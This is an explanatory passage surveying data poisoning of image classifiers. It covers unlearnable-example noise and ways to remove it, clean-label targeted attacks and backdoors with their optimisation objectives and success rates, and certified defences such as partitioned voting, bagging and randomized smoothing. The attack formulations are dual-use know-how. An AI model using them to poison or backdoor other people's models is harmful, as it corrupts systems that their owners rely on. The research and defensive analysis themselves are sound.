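*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) describes noise intended to survive adversarial training. The method minimises the loss that remains after the scraper's changes, which adds a maximisation inside the two minimisations of Huang and colleagues. The improvement disappeared when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed a few training settings, and adversarial training on these images reached 87.1% accuracy, about the same as on clean ones.

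### Cheaper ways to remove the noise

The projection in the table is based directly on the shortcut explanation. The scraper trains a linear classifier on the altered images and takes its ten weight vectors, one for each class. These are the directions along which a linear classifier most easily separates the classes, so they probably contain the noise. The scraper then removes each image's components along those ten directions, out of 3,072 in total, and trains a network on what remains.

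Using a linear classifier to find the directions that separate the noise by class, then removing them from the images, works very well when all images of a class share the same noise. It takes little more computation than ordinary training. It fails against autoregressive noise, which has no such directions. It also fails against class-targeted error-maximising noise. A linear classifier can separate that noise perfectly when given the noise alone, but the scraper has only the images with the noise added, and a classifier trained on those doesn't necessarily find the noise.

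Data augmentation, which varies the training images at random, had mixed results. Fowl and colleagues tried blurring, adding noise and three methods that mix images or cut pieces out of them, but none raised accuracy above 16% against their poisoning noise. Huang and colleagues tried four types of augmentation against their error-minimising noise. Accuracy reached at most 58.5%, and they called the noise fairly robust.

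Converting the images to greyscale is much simpler and undoes that noise almost completely. Liu and colleagues trained on greyscale versions of the altered images and got 89.2% accuracy, slightly more than the 88.8% they got from clean greyscale images. The shortcut in error-minimising noise therefore seems to depend on colour. JPEG compression may also help, because it usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness and discards fine detail. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, so fragile noise could disappear before anyone scrapes them.

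### Pretrained networks

In all the CIFAR-10 experiments above, the scraper trains from scratch, but many people start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a ResNet-18 pretrained on clean ImageNet pictures and continued training all its layers on altered CIFAR-10 images. It reached 61.8% accuracy with error-minimising noise, compared with 84.1% with clean images in the same set-up. One later type of noise had almost no effect, and the network reached 82.7%.

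This is probably because a pretrained network already has features for recognising objects. Using them may be as easy as learning the noise, so the noise is no longer much of a shortcut. Test accuracy on clean images fell as Li and colleagues gradually replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, which supports this explanation. They also found that during training with error-minimising noise, the weights of a pretrained network moved about as far as they did on clean data, and much further than those of a network trained from scratch.

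The size of the effect depends on the network and the data. With one method, ResNet-18 reached only 23.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the larger ResNet-50 reached 71.4%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, error-minimising noise still reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy from 91.0% to 37.6%. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals in 100 classes, it made almost no difference (55.5% compared with 55.7%). Perhaps ImageNet features are less useful for reading digits, but two datasets aren't enough to tell.

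Li and colleagues propose BAIT, a kind of noise meant to override a pretrained network's existing features. They repeatedly train a pretrained network on images that carry the noise for their own class, then adjust each class's noise so that images of other classes get that class's label when they carry it. For example, an image of a dog with the "ship" noise should be classified as a ship. BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and to 20.8% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give only 1%.

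### Whether data can be truly unlearnable

The evidence that any of this noise works comes from particular networks and training methods, and several types stopped working against newer ones. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) attempts to provide proofs instead.

No proof that these changes prevent learning could cover every possible learner. People can still recognise the altered pictures, and the labels are correct, so the data contain what is needed to learn the task. Any proof has to be limited to certain networks or training methods, and the scraper can use others.

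A scraper who fails today can also keep the files and try again when a better method appears. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that owners can't change pictures once they have published them, so the noise has to withstand future methods as well as current ones.

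## Correctly labelled poison aimed at a single test example

To make a picture collection unlearnable, its owner has to alter nearly every image. An attacker who wants only one wrong prediction needs to alter far fewer, and in some settings a single image is enough. An attacker who controls the labels could easily do this by adding the target image to the training data with the wrong label, since a network that fits its training data would then misclassify it. A clean-label attacker has to cause the same error using only correctly labelled images, and can't alter the target.

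### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do this with a method known as feature collision. The attacker picks a target image t, for instance a fish, and a base image b from the class that the network should wrongly assign to it, for instance a dog. The poison p is a slightly altered copy of b:

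p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The term f(x) is the list of the network's activations for x just before its final linear layer, and the space of all such lists is called feature space. Making ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² small gives the poison almost the same features as the fish. Making ‖x − b‖² small keeps its pixels close to those of the dog picture, so a person will label it "dog". The number β sets the balance between these two goals. Both can be small at once because tiny changes in the pixels can greatly change a network's features, which is also why adversarial examples exist.

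The attack suits transfer learning, where the victim takes a pretrained network, keeps its weights fixed and trains only a new final layer. The attacker has to know the pretrained network but not the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider this realistic because many people build on the same few public networks.

The final layer is a linear classifier in feature space. Suppose it predicts "dog" when the score ⟨θ, f(x)⟩ + c is positive. A classifier trained on clean data gives the poison a negative score, since its features are those of a fish. Its label is "dog", however, so training on it moves the boundary until its score is positive. The target's score can't be much lower:

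score(t) ≥ score(p) − ‖θ‖ ‖f(t) − f(p)‖

If the poison ends up closer to the target than to the boundary, the target must also be on the "dog" side. Nothing in the training set directly counteracts this, because the target isn't in it.

### Why one poisoned image was enough

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a task that Koh and Liang had used, telling dogs from fish with features from InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet. The clean training set had 900 images of each class. They ran a separate experiment targeting each of the 1,099 test images, adding one poisoned image to the training set each time. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's attack based on influence functions. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Overall accuracy, which was 99.5% without poison, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4.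 The attack also succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel to 2 out of 255 brightness levels.

A single poison image among 1,801 training images turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, with little effect on accuracy. For a turn of this size, the weight vector has to gain a component perpendicular to its old direction that is about 0.42 times as long as its component along that direction. One image could do this because the classifier had 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and therefore more weights than training examples. Shafahi and colleagues explain that such a classifier can always fit all its training data, including the poison, as long as no two images are duplicates.

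There are also too few clean images to prevent the turn. With 1,800 images in 2,048 dimensions, there are at least 248 independent directions in which every clean training image has a component of zero. Turning the boundary in one of these directions changes the scores of the poison and the target without changing the score of any clean training image, so the clean data contribute no resistance in these directions in the influence formula.

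Adding a third class, cats, brought the totals to 2,700 clean images and 6,144 weights, and the attack still succeeded on all 100 targets tried. Shafahi and colleagues caution that the attack doesn't always reach a 100% success rate in transfer learning.

### When the earlier layers also train

The attack is much weaker when the victim trains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues trained a small version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10, then continued training it for ten epochs with one poisoned frog image in the data, aimed at an airplane image. The attack failed. Before the extra training, the poisoned frog and the airplane lay in almost the same place in feature space. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly rotated.

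The poison exploits a flaw in the network's early layers, which give a picture of a frog the features of an airplane. When those layers can change, training on the correctly labelled poison corrects the flaw and so works against the attacker's optimisation.

To make the correction harder, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image, replacing b with 0.3t + 0.7b before optimising the poison. They also used 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base image. The network then had to find features that separate the target from all 50, although each contains a trace of it. In successful attacks, training instead moved the target into the base class along with the poison, while the boundary still turned by only a fraction of a degree.

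With 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify randomly chosen birds as dogs about 60% of the time and airplanes as frogs 53% of the time. It succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. In an example that Shafahi and colleagues analyse, the attack failed when they left out the overlay, the feature-collision step or the variety of base images. Using many altered copies of one base image fails because it works like adversarial training.

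The overlay also makes it less clear that the poison is clean-label. At 30% opacity it was hard to see in the dog images, but some of the frog images looked altered. The setting that Shafahi and colleagues call "end-to-end training" is a form of fine-tuning, because the victim started from weights that the attacker knew and that came from training on the same dataset. If the network were trained from scratch, the attacker would have no fixed features to aim at.

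### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also fails easily when the victim uses a different network, because a poison that matches the target's features in one network may not match them in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed the requirement. Their convex polytope attack places several poisoned images around the target in feature space, without requiring any of them to be close to it:

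minimise over p₁, …, p_k and c₁, …, c_k: ‖f(t) − Σⱼ cⱼ f(pⱼ)‖²

The numbers cⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1, and each pⱼ must stay within a perturbation bound of its base image. If the minimum is zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features.

A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If two poisoned images have scores of 1 and 3 and the target lies halfway between them, the target's score is 2. Any linear classifier that puts all the poison on the "ship" side therefore puts the target there too. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the target lies outside the region spanned by the poison, some linear classifier separates it from the poison.

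To make the poison work on unknown networks, the attacker optimises it against many substitute networks at once, allowing different weights cⱼ for each. Randomly switching off some of each network's units during this process adds variety. The guarantee still rarely applies exactly to a new network. Five points span at most four dimensions of a feature space that usually has hundreds, so the target will almost never lie exactly among them, and the attacker has to rely on it being close enough.

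Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of which were poisoned ships. They repeated the attack for 50 different target images of frogs. When only the last layer was trainable, the convex polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of the eight architectures, while feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time. The attacker's substitute networks did not include two of the eight architectures.

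The attack almost always failed when all layers were trainable. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded the target at several layers instead of only before the last one. This raised the success rate above 60% on every architecture the attacker used as a substitute. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the substitutes' designs. The victim networks again started from pretrained weights.

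### Looking two training steps ahead

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) returned to the bilevel problem and successfully attacked networks trained from scratch. Like the back-gradient attack, MetaPoison applies the chain rule to a sequence of training steps, but it uses only two steps, which lead to the weights θ₂. The attacker then changes the poisoned images in the direction that lowers ℓ(θ₂; t, y_adv), the loss on the target t with the attacker's chosen label y_adv.

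Two steps capture little of the eventual response, and would capture 19% of it in the earlier calculation with a step size times curvature of 0.1. But the attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or the order of the training data, so an exact answer for one training run isn't very useful. Huang, Geiping and colleagues found that poison made with a single network overfits to that network and fails on others. They argue that following fewer steps reduces both this overfitting and numerical error.

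They therefore average the attack over 24 networks, each at a different epoch of training:

1. For each network, the attacker follows two training steps on the clean and poisoned data and calculates the target's loss.
2. The attacker averages these losses and moves the poisoned images one step in the direction that lowers the average, keeping them within the perturbation bound.
3. Each network trains for one more epoch on clean data. Any network that has reached the last epoch starts again from new random weights.
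4. The attacker repeats these steps 60 times.

Making 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images this way takes about six hours on one GPU. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 levels and can also shift colours slightly.

In the fine-tuning setting of Shafahi and colleagues, MetaPoison needed about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000 to reach a 100% success rate, without any overlay or colour shift. To test it on training from scratch, Huang, Geiping and colleagues chose ten target images for each pair of classes and trained six new networks for each target. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the success rate was 40–90%, depending on the architecture and the classes. With poisoned dog images, ResNet20 classified the target bird as a dog 72% of the time. Feature collision never succeeded on this task. MetaPoison's success rate fell steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%,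 though a single poisoned dog image occasionally worked.

Poison images made with ResNet20 also succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, and random crops and flips during training reduced success only moderately. The hardest test was Google's AutoML service, which trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the architecture or settings, so the attacker knew only the training data. With 0.5% of that data poisoned, the attack succeeded in just over 15% of 20 trained models, or three or four of them.

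MetaPoison lets the attacker specify the desired outcome directly, so the attacker can also pursue goals that feature collision can't achieve. In one experiment, the attacker altered pictures of birds, making up 10% of the training set, so that the network would fail to recognise another bird. This worked in all 20 trained networks. A person might similarly avoid recognition by submitting altered photos of themselves.

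### Matching gradients

In *Witches' Brew* (2021), Jonas Geiping and colleagues avoid following the training steps altogether. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and g_p the average gradient on the poisoned images with their correct labels. A small training step of size η on the poison changes the target's loss by about −η⟨g_t, g_p⟩. The attacker therefore alters the images to make the two gradients point in the same direction:

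minimise over D_p: 1 − ⟨g_t, g_p⟩ / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

If the gradients are aligned, any step that helps the network fit the poison also pushes it towards the wrong label for the target. Their inner product is the one in the influence formula with the inverse Hessian removed, so the attacker avoids the part of that calculation that takes the most computation. But the alignment is guaranteed only near the weights where the attacker calculated it, and a victim's network passes through many other weights during training.

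Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared poisoning attacks on a common benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. Against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching did far better than five other attacks, succeeding 26% of the time with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training set). The comparison did not include MetaPoison.

### Backdoors with correct labels

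In a simple backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to images of many kinds and gives them all the same label, so a person checking the data would notice that most of the labels are wrong. Adding the pattern only to correctly labelled images avoids this, but a network can usually recognise those images without the pattern and so is unlikely to learn it. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) solved this with label-consistent backdoors. Their method first alters each image slightly to raise a trained network's loss on it, which makes the image's real content harder to use, and then adds the pattern. The pattern becomes the easiest way to predict the label, much like the shortcuts in unlearnable data. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated one of the original experiments with 500 altered CIFAR-10 images and a 3 × 3 pixel pattern, the attack succeeded 86% of the time.

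### The attacks under common conditions

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers used different networks, datasets and limits on the poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the original conditions and got success rates of 92% for feature collision and 88% for the convex polytope attack. They then changed one condition at a time and ran 100 trials for each change, with randomly chosen classes and images.

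Most of the changes that made the tests more realistic weakened the attacks. The original experiments had trained the victims with Adam and without data augmentation. With stochastic gradient descent and random crops and flips, the success rate fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for the convex polytope attack. Both rates fell below 20% when the victim used an architecture that the attacker hadn't prepared for. Every attack also became less effective when pixels could change by only 8 out of 255 levels. The convex polytope attack had allowed changes of 25.5 levels, which left some images extremely noisy. One feature-collision "cat" was no longer recognisable, so a person could not have confirmed that its label was correct.

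Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image before testing it. The attacker therefore needs to know the exact image the victim's network will receive. Knowing this is realistic for an uploaded file but not for a camera's photo of a passing car, since no two photos are identical.

The benchmark uses a bound of 8 out of 255. In its fine-tuning tests on CIFAR-10, the victim takes a network pretrained on a different dataset and trains a new last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of which are poisoned. The table shows success rates in per cent.

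| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, known network | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, unseen networks | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | 32 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

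Bullseye polytope, a later version of the convex polytope attack, aims to centre the poisoned examples around the target in feature space. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses feature collision to give poisoned images features similar to those of an image with the trigger, without the trigger being visible in them.

Some of the low figures may not reflect any effect of the poison. A clean network that misclassifies 6% of test images, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would give a target the attacker's chosen label 0.7% of the time by chance. The rates of 0.7–1.3% for training from scratch are hardly different from that. Each TinyImageNet figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 trials. The two highest rates, 44% and 32%, have standard errors of about 10 percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be chance.

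Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of an attack's size. When they kept the share at 1% and varied the dataset size, success rates changed considerably but in no consistent direction. The ranking of feature collision and the convex polytope attack also reversed.

### Easy and hard targets

A single success rate also hides large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran gradient matching against 100 airplanes from the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried all nine wrong labels for each airplane, which made 900 attacks, and trained eight networks from scratch for each attack, with 1% of the training set poisoned. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked on all eight networks and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

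This average is three times the 26% in the benchmark. The attacker in these experiments knew the architecture, whereas Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three architectures, only one of which the attacker had. They also trained for 200 epochs instead of 40. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but no experiment has separated their effects.

To predict which targets are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded, after each of 40 epochs, whether each network classified a test image correctly. The share of correct predictions is the image's score. The networks classified one car correctly about 3,995 times out of 4,000 and another 68% of the time; attacks succeeded 22% of the time on the first and 90% on the second. Among airplanes, the average attack success rate was 47% for the 50 with the highest scores and 94% for the 50 with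 the lowest.

Some of the easiest targets are images that clean networks already get wrong. Attacks on a third car succeeded 99% of the time, but clean networks classified it correctly only 110 times out of 4,000. Later in their analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label because the clean network already gave the attacker's label. An attack doesn't demonstrate much power when it produces a label the clean network already gave.

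The score is also less useful for ordinary images than for the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye polytope, the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, the score didn't reliably predict success, and in one comparison the images with the lowest scores were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that TinyImageNet's 500 training images per class are too few for stable predictions.

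More poison doesn't remove the differences between images. In a test on the ten highest-scoring images, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. For the ten lowest-scoring images, a poisoned share of 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate.

Xu and colleagues also estimate the minimum amount of poison needed for each target. They change a clean network's weights by a single gradient step, just large enough to give the target the wrong label, then apply the threshold that Lu and colleagues derived for reaching a chosen model. The average thresholds were between 0.04% and 0.34%, compared with 10–63% for the generally inaccurate networks in the availability attacks. A network that misclassifies one chosen image can be very similar to a clean one, so the poison has much less to change. In eight of the ten classes, the wrong label that attacks produced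 most often had a lower threshold than the one they produced least often, but these differences were small compared with the variation within each class.

They recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. This makes sense for an attacker who needs one particular prediction, such as the identity of a specific person. But an attacker who would accept any of a thousand mistakes can choose an easy target. For a defender facing that attacker, the most vulnerable images matter more than the average or hardest ones.

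### Voting among nearest neighbours

In a feature collision attack, a poisoned frog image aimed at an airplane has airplanes as neighbours in feature space, which a defender can look for. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, find the k nearest neighbours of every training image in feature space and remove the image if its label isn't the most common one among them. This filter compares labels, whereas the nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues evaded with copies compares distances.

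The number k has to be large enough that the poisoned images can't outvote the genuine ones. If five poisoned images are close together and k is 11, at most four of each one's neighbours are also poisoned, and the other seven will mostly belong to the target's class. A defender doesn't know how many poisoned images there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. For a class of 5,000, an attacker would then need thousands of poisoned images close together to win the vote.

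The neighbour-vote defence removed 799 of 800 feature-collision images and all 510 convex-polytope images, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. It also removed 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision test and 4.3% in the convex-polytope test. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a rate of 0.6% means discarding about 300 clean images to catch 50 poisoned ones. Adversarial training stopped 98.6% of the convex-polytope attacks without removing any images, but it reduced accuracy to 85%, compared with 94% for the neighbour vote.

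The vote becomes unreliable when the target's class is much smaller than the others, because there may not be enough genuine neighbours to outvote the poison. The vote succeeded less often when the target's class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Duplicating images in the smaller class until all classes were the same size almost completely solved this problem.

A more serious limitation is that the defence depends on the poison lying among images of another class. Peri and colleagues acknowledge this and tested only the two attacks designed to put it there. Huang, Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of MetaPoison images and found the poison neither next to the target nor within the target's class. They suggest that neighbour-based defences may therefore be less effective, although they did not test one.

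The defender in these experiments also had a network trained entirely on clean data, which supplied the features for the vote. Someone who trains from scratch on scraped images may not have such a network. They could use one trained on the poisoned data instead, but that training may already have moved the poison back among images with its own label, as it did with the single poisoned frog, and the vote would then keep it.

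## Certified defences for neural networks

The neighbour vote has no certificate, and the 2017 loss bound doesn't cover neural networks. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) certify neural networks by training many of them and arranging the data so that each training example can influence only one. This avoids having to calculate how far poison could move the networks' weights.

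### Dividing the data and taking a vote

The defender chooses a number of groups, k, and proceeds as follows:

1. The defender calculates a whole number, called a hash, from the content of each training example. Levine and Feizi add up the image's pixel values. The remainder after dividing this number by k decides which group the example joins.
2. The defender trains one network on each group.
3. For a new input, each network votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

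The hash that assigns each example to a group has to depend on that example alone. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a file, inserting one example would move all the later ones into different groups. Training also has to be deterministic, so that the same group always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images in each group before training and fix the random seeds.

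Now suppose an attacker inserts one example. It joins one group, and the other k − 1 groups stay exactly as they were, so their networks and votes don't change either. The network trained on the altered group may behave in any way at all, but it has only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. Deleting an example has the same effect. After r insertions or deletions, a lead of m votes is therefore still at least m − 2r. If ties go to the winner, the prediction can't change as long as

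r ≤ ⌊m/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the runner-up, the winner needs a lead of at least one vote, and the limit is ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋.

For example, 50 networks might cast 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 8 for other classes, giving "cat" a lead of 18. Nine poisoned examples could at most produce a tie at 21 votes each, so the prediction is safe against nine if "cat" wins ties. A tenth could make "dog" win by 22 votes to 20. If "dog" wins ties, the prediction is safe against only eight.

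Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different group. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers only four altered images, however small the alterations are. This matters for clean-label attacks, which often alter images already in the training set.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network's loss or what the attacker knows. An attacker who understands the hash can choose the group that each poisoned example joins, but the proof already covers the case where every poisoned example corrupts a different network. Unlike the 2017 method, this one doesn't require the defender to have clean data to calculate the certificate. If the data in hand give a lead of 18 votes, any dataset within nine changes of them gives the same prediction. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than nine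 changes. The certificate guarantees only that the poison did not change the prediction, which may still be wrong.

### A floor on accuracy

Certificates for single predictions together limit how much an availability attack can reduce accuracy. Suppose that, without poison, the vote classifies 5,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, each with a large enough lead to survive nine changes to the training data. Those 5,000 predictions stay correct whichever nine examples the attacker inserts, so accuracy on the test set can't fall below 50%. For new images from the same distribution, this lower bound is an estimate with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

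The true worst case is usually better than this floor. Each image's certificate covers the poison that is worst for that image, but an availability attack has to use the same poison against all of them. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, give the example of an attacker who can change either of two predictions but not both. Neither prediction has a certificate, yet accuracy can't fall below 50%. They also calculated a floor for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using 50 groups and a single change, and got 68.8%, compared with 67.9% from the separate certificates. They describe the direct calculation as computationally inefficient and report it only for a single change.

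### How much poison the certificates cover

The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Groups | Images per group | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
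| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

On MNIST, 509 changes are 0.85% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, nine changes are 0.018% of the 50,000 training images. Papers on availability attacks often use ε = 3%, which on CIFAR-10 is 1,500 images, about 170 times as many as nine.

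This method could hardly close the gap on CIFAR-10. Since the lead can't exceed k votes, certifying 1,500 changes takes at least 3,000 groups. Each group would then contain about 17 images from ten classes, and networks trained on 50 images are already right only 23% of the time. But the proof assumes that one example is enough to change a network's vote, which may rarely be true, so a tenth poisoned image might do no harm even though the guarantee doesn't cover it.

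Splitting the training data into groups lowers accuracy on clean data because each network trains on so few images. Voting recovers part of this loss, since the networks make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the vote reaches 70% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset reaches about 95%. Levine and Feizi used a different architecture, so not all of the difference comes from the grouping. More groups allow larger certificates but make each network weaker, so the best number of groups depends on the size of the attack the defender expects. Wang and colleagues report that 46.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images are certified against ten changes with 50 groups, and 44.3% with 250 groups. Against 20 changes, the figures are 19.4% with 50 groups and 34.0% with 250.

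### Using each example more than once

Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, gives larger certificates while still training each network on about 1/k of the data. It divides the training set into kd parts and gives each part to d of kd networks. Each inserted example still reaches 1/k of the networks, but the certificates are larger because they take into account how those particular networks vote.

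If k is 50 and d is 32, there are 1,600 networks, and an inserted example enters the training data of 32 of them. If all 32 vote for the winning class, the example could reduce the lead by 64 votes. But if 20 vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other classes, the lead can fall by at most 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 votes. To certify a prediction against r changes, the defender adds up these maximum losses for the r most damaging parts and checks that the lead is large enough.

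With these settings, the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Half of the test images are now certified against ten changes instead of nine, but the defender has to train 1,600 networks instead of 50. The largest gain Wang and colleagues report on any of their three datasets is 4.8 percentage points.

### The vote on a larger dataset

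Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the original method on ImageNet, with its 1.28 million training images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. A single network was 52.5% accurate. With three groups, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and three votes can certify at most one change. With 16 groups, accuracy fell to 18.3%, and the certificates covered at most eight changes, or 0.0006% of the data.

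They also made the networks narrower as the number of groups grew, to save computation, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy. With four groups, the vote was 32.1% accurate, whereas a single network of the same reduced width reached 50.7% when trained on all the data. The vote did better on an easier task, in which a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the 100 ranked highest out of 1,000. On that task, using 16 groups reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2%.

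Computation was less of a problem than accuracy. The computation a network requires grows roughly with the square of its width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width by √k. Training all 16 networks then took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one. Prediction took about six to eight times as long.

To choose k, they suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples a network needs to reach the desired accuracy, which is the ratio N/n from the Lethal Dose Conjecture. A defender can estimate this ratio with little compute by training one network on a fraction of the data.

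Wang and Feizi also measured how well the vote works beyond its certificates. They put a black square on some training images, changed the labels of those images to one chosen class, and counted how often the square later produced that class. With 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single network and 23% of the time against 16 groups. With 384 poisoned images, only 0.03% of the data, it succeeded 97% of the time even against 16 groups. When the square was a single pixel, using 16 groups reduced the success rate of an attack with 3,843 poisoned images from 81% to 2%.

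Their explanation is that dividing the data reduces the number of poisoned images in each group but not their share, and these attacks need a certain number to work. The attacker did not try to adapt the poison to the defence, so these results are less reliable than the certificates.

### Random samples instead of fixed groups

In 2021, Jinyuan Jia and colleagues derived certificates for bagging, an older way of combining models. The defender trains many networks, each on a random sample of the training set, and takes a vote. Suppose each sample consists of 1,000 draws, with replacement, from 50,000 images. If an attacker has altered ten images, the chance that a sample contains none of them is (1 − 10/50,000)^1,000, or about 82%. The poison therefore affects at most 18% of the votes. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 36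 percentage points, so any larger lead is safe.

Nobody can train a network on every possible sample, so the defender estimates the vote shares from a limited number of networks. The resulting certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that the errors accumulate when a system makes an unlimited number of predictions.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into fixed groups certified more than 46% of test images against ten poisoned examples, while bagging and a similar method certified less than 40%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the last two methods, which use random sampling, because their guarantees also cover altered images without counting each one as two changes.

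### Adding noise to labels and images

Defenders can also limit an attacker's influence with randomized smoothing, which adds so much random noise to the training data that a few deliberate changes make little difference. Researchers first developed the technique to protect trained models from altered inputs, and Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to label flips in 2020. In principle, the defender flips each training label with a fixed probability, trains a classifier, repeats this many times and takes the most common prediction.

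A simple bound shows why this works. Suppose there are two classes and the defender flips each label with probability 0.4. If two datasets differ in one label, any noisy version is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from one as from the other. If 10% of the classifiers predict the wrong class, one malicious flip can raise this share to at most 15%, two to 22.5%, three to about 34% and four to about 51%. Three flips therefore cannot change the majority vote. Published certificates use sharper calculations and cover more flips.

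Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training many models by using linear classifiers, for which they can calculate the average result exactly. The guarantee therefore holds with certainty, but it covers only label flips and linear classifiers. These classifiers may use features from a neural network trained without labels. The noise also reduces accuracy. Levine and Feizi report that Rosenfeld and colleagues' method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flips. On MNIST, its clean accuracy was below 60%, and it couldn't certify most test images against 200 flips.

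Adding noise to the images can protect against clean-label changes, but the certificates cover only small changes. For one such method on MNIST-1-7, Levine and Feizi cite a largest certified distance of 2. This is the total distance across all pixels of all 13,007 training images, apparently on a scale where full brightness is 1. Changing every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 8/255 moves that image by 0.88. Distances combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so a total of 2 covers such a change to only five images.

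*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random sampling with noise on images, labels and the test input. Its certificates can account for both how many training examples an attacker alters and how much each one changes. They therefore suit clean-label attacks better than the partition certificate, which treats a tiny alteration the same as a completely new image. However, they don't cover attackers who insert or delete examples.

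### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a training set by ensuring that no single record affects the result much. The same property limits poisoning. In its strictest form, it requires that for any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on A gives a model in S) ≤ eᵛ · P(training on B gives a model in S)

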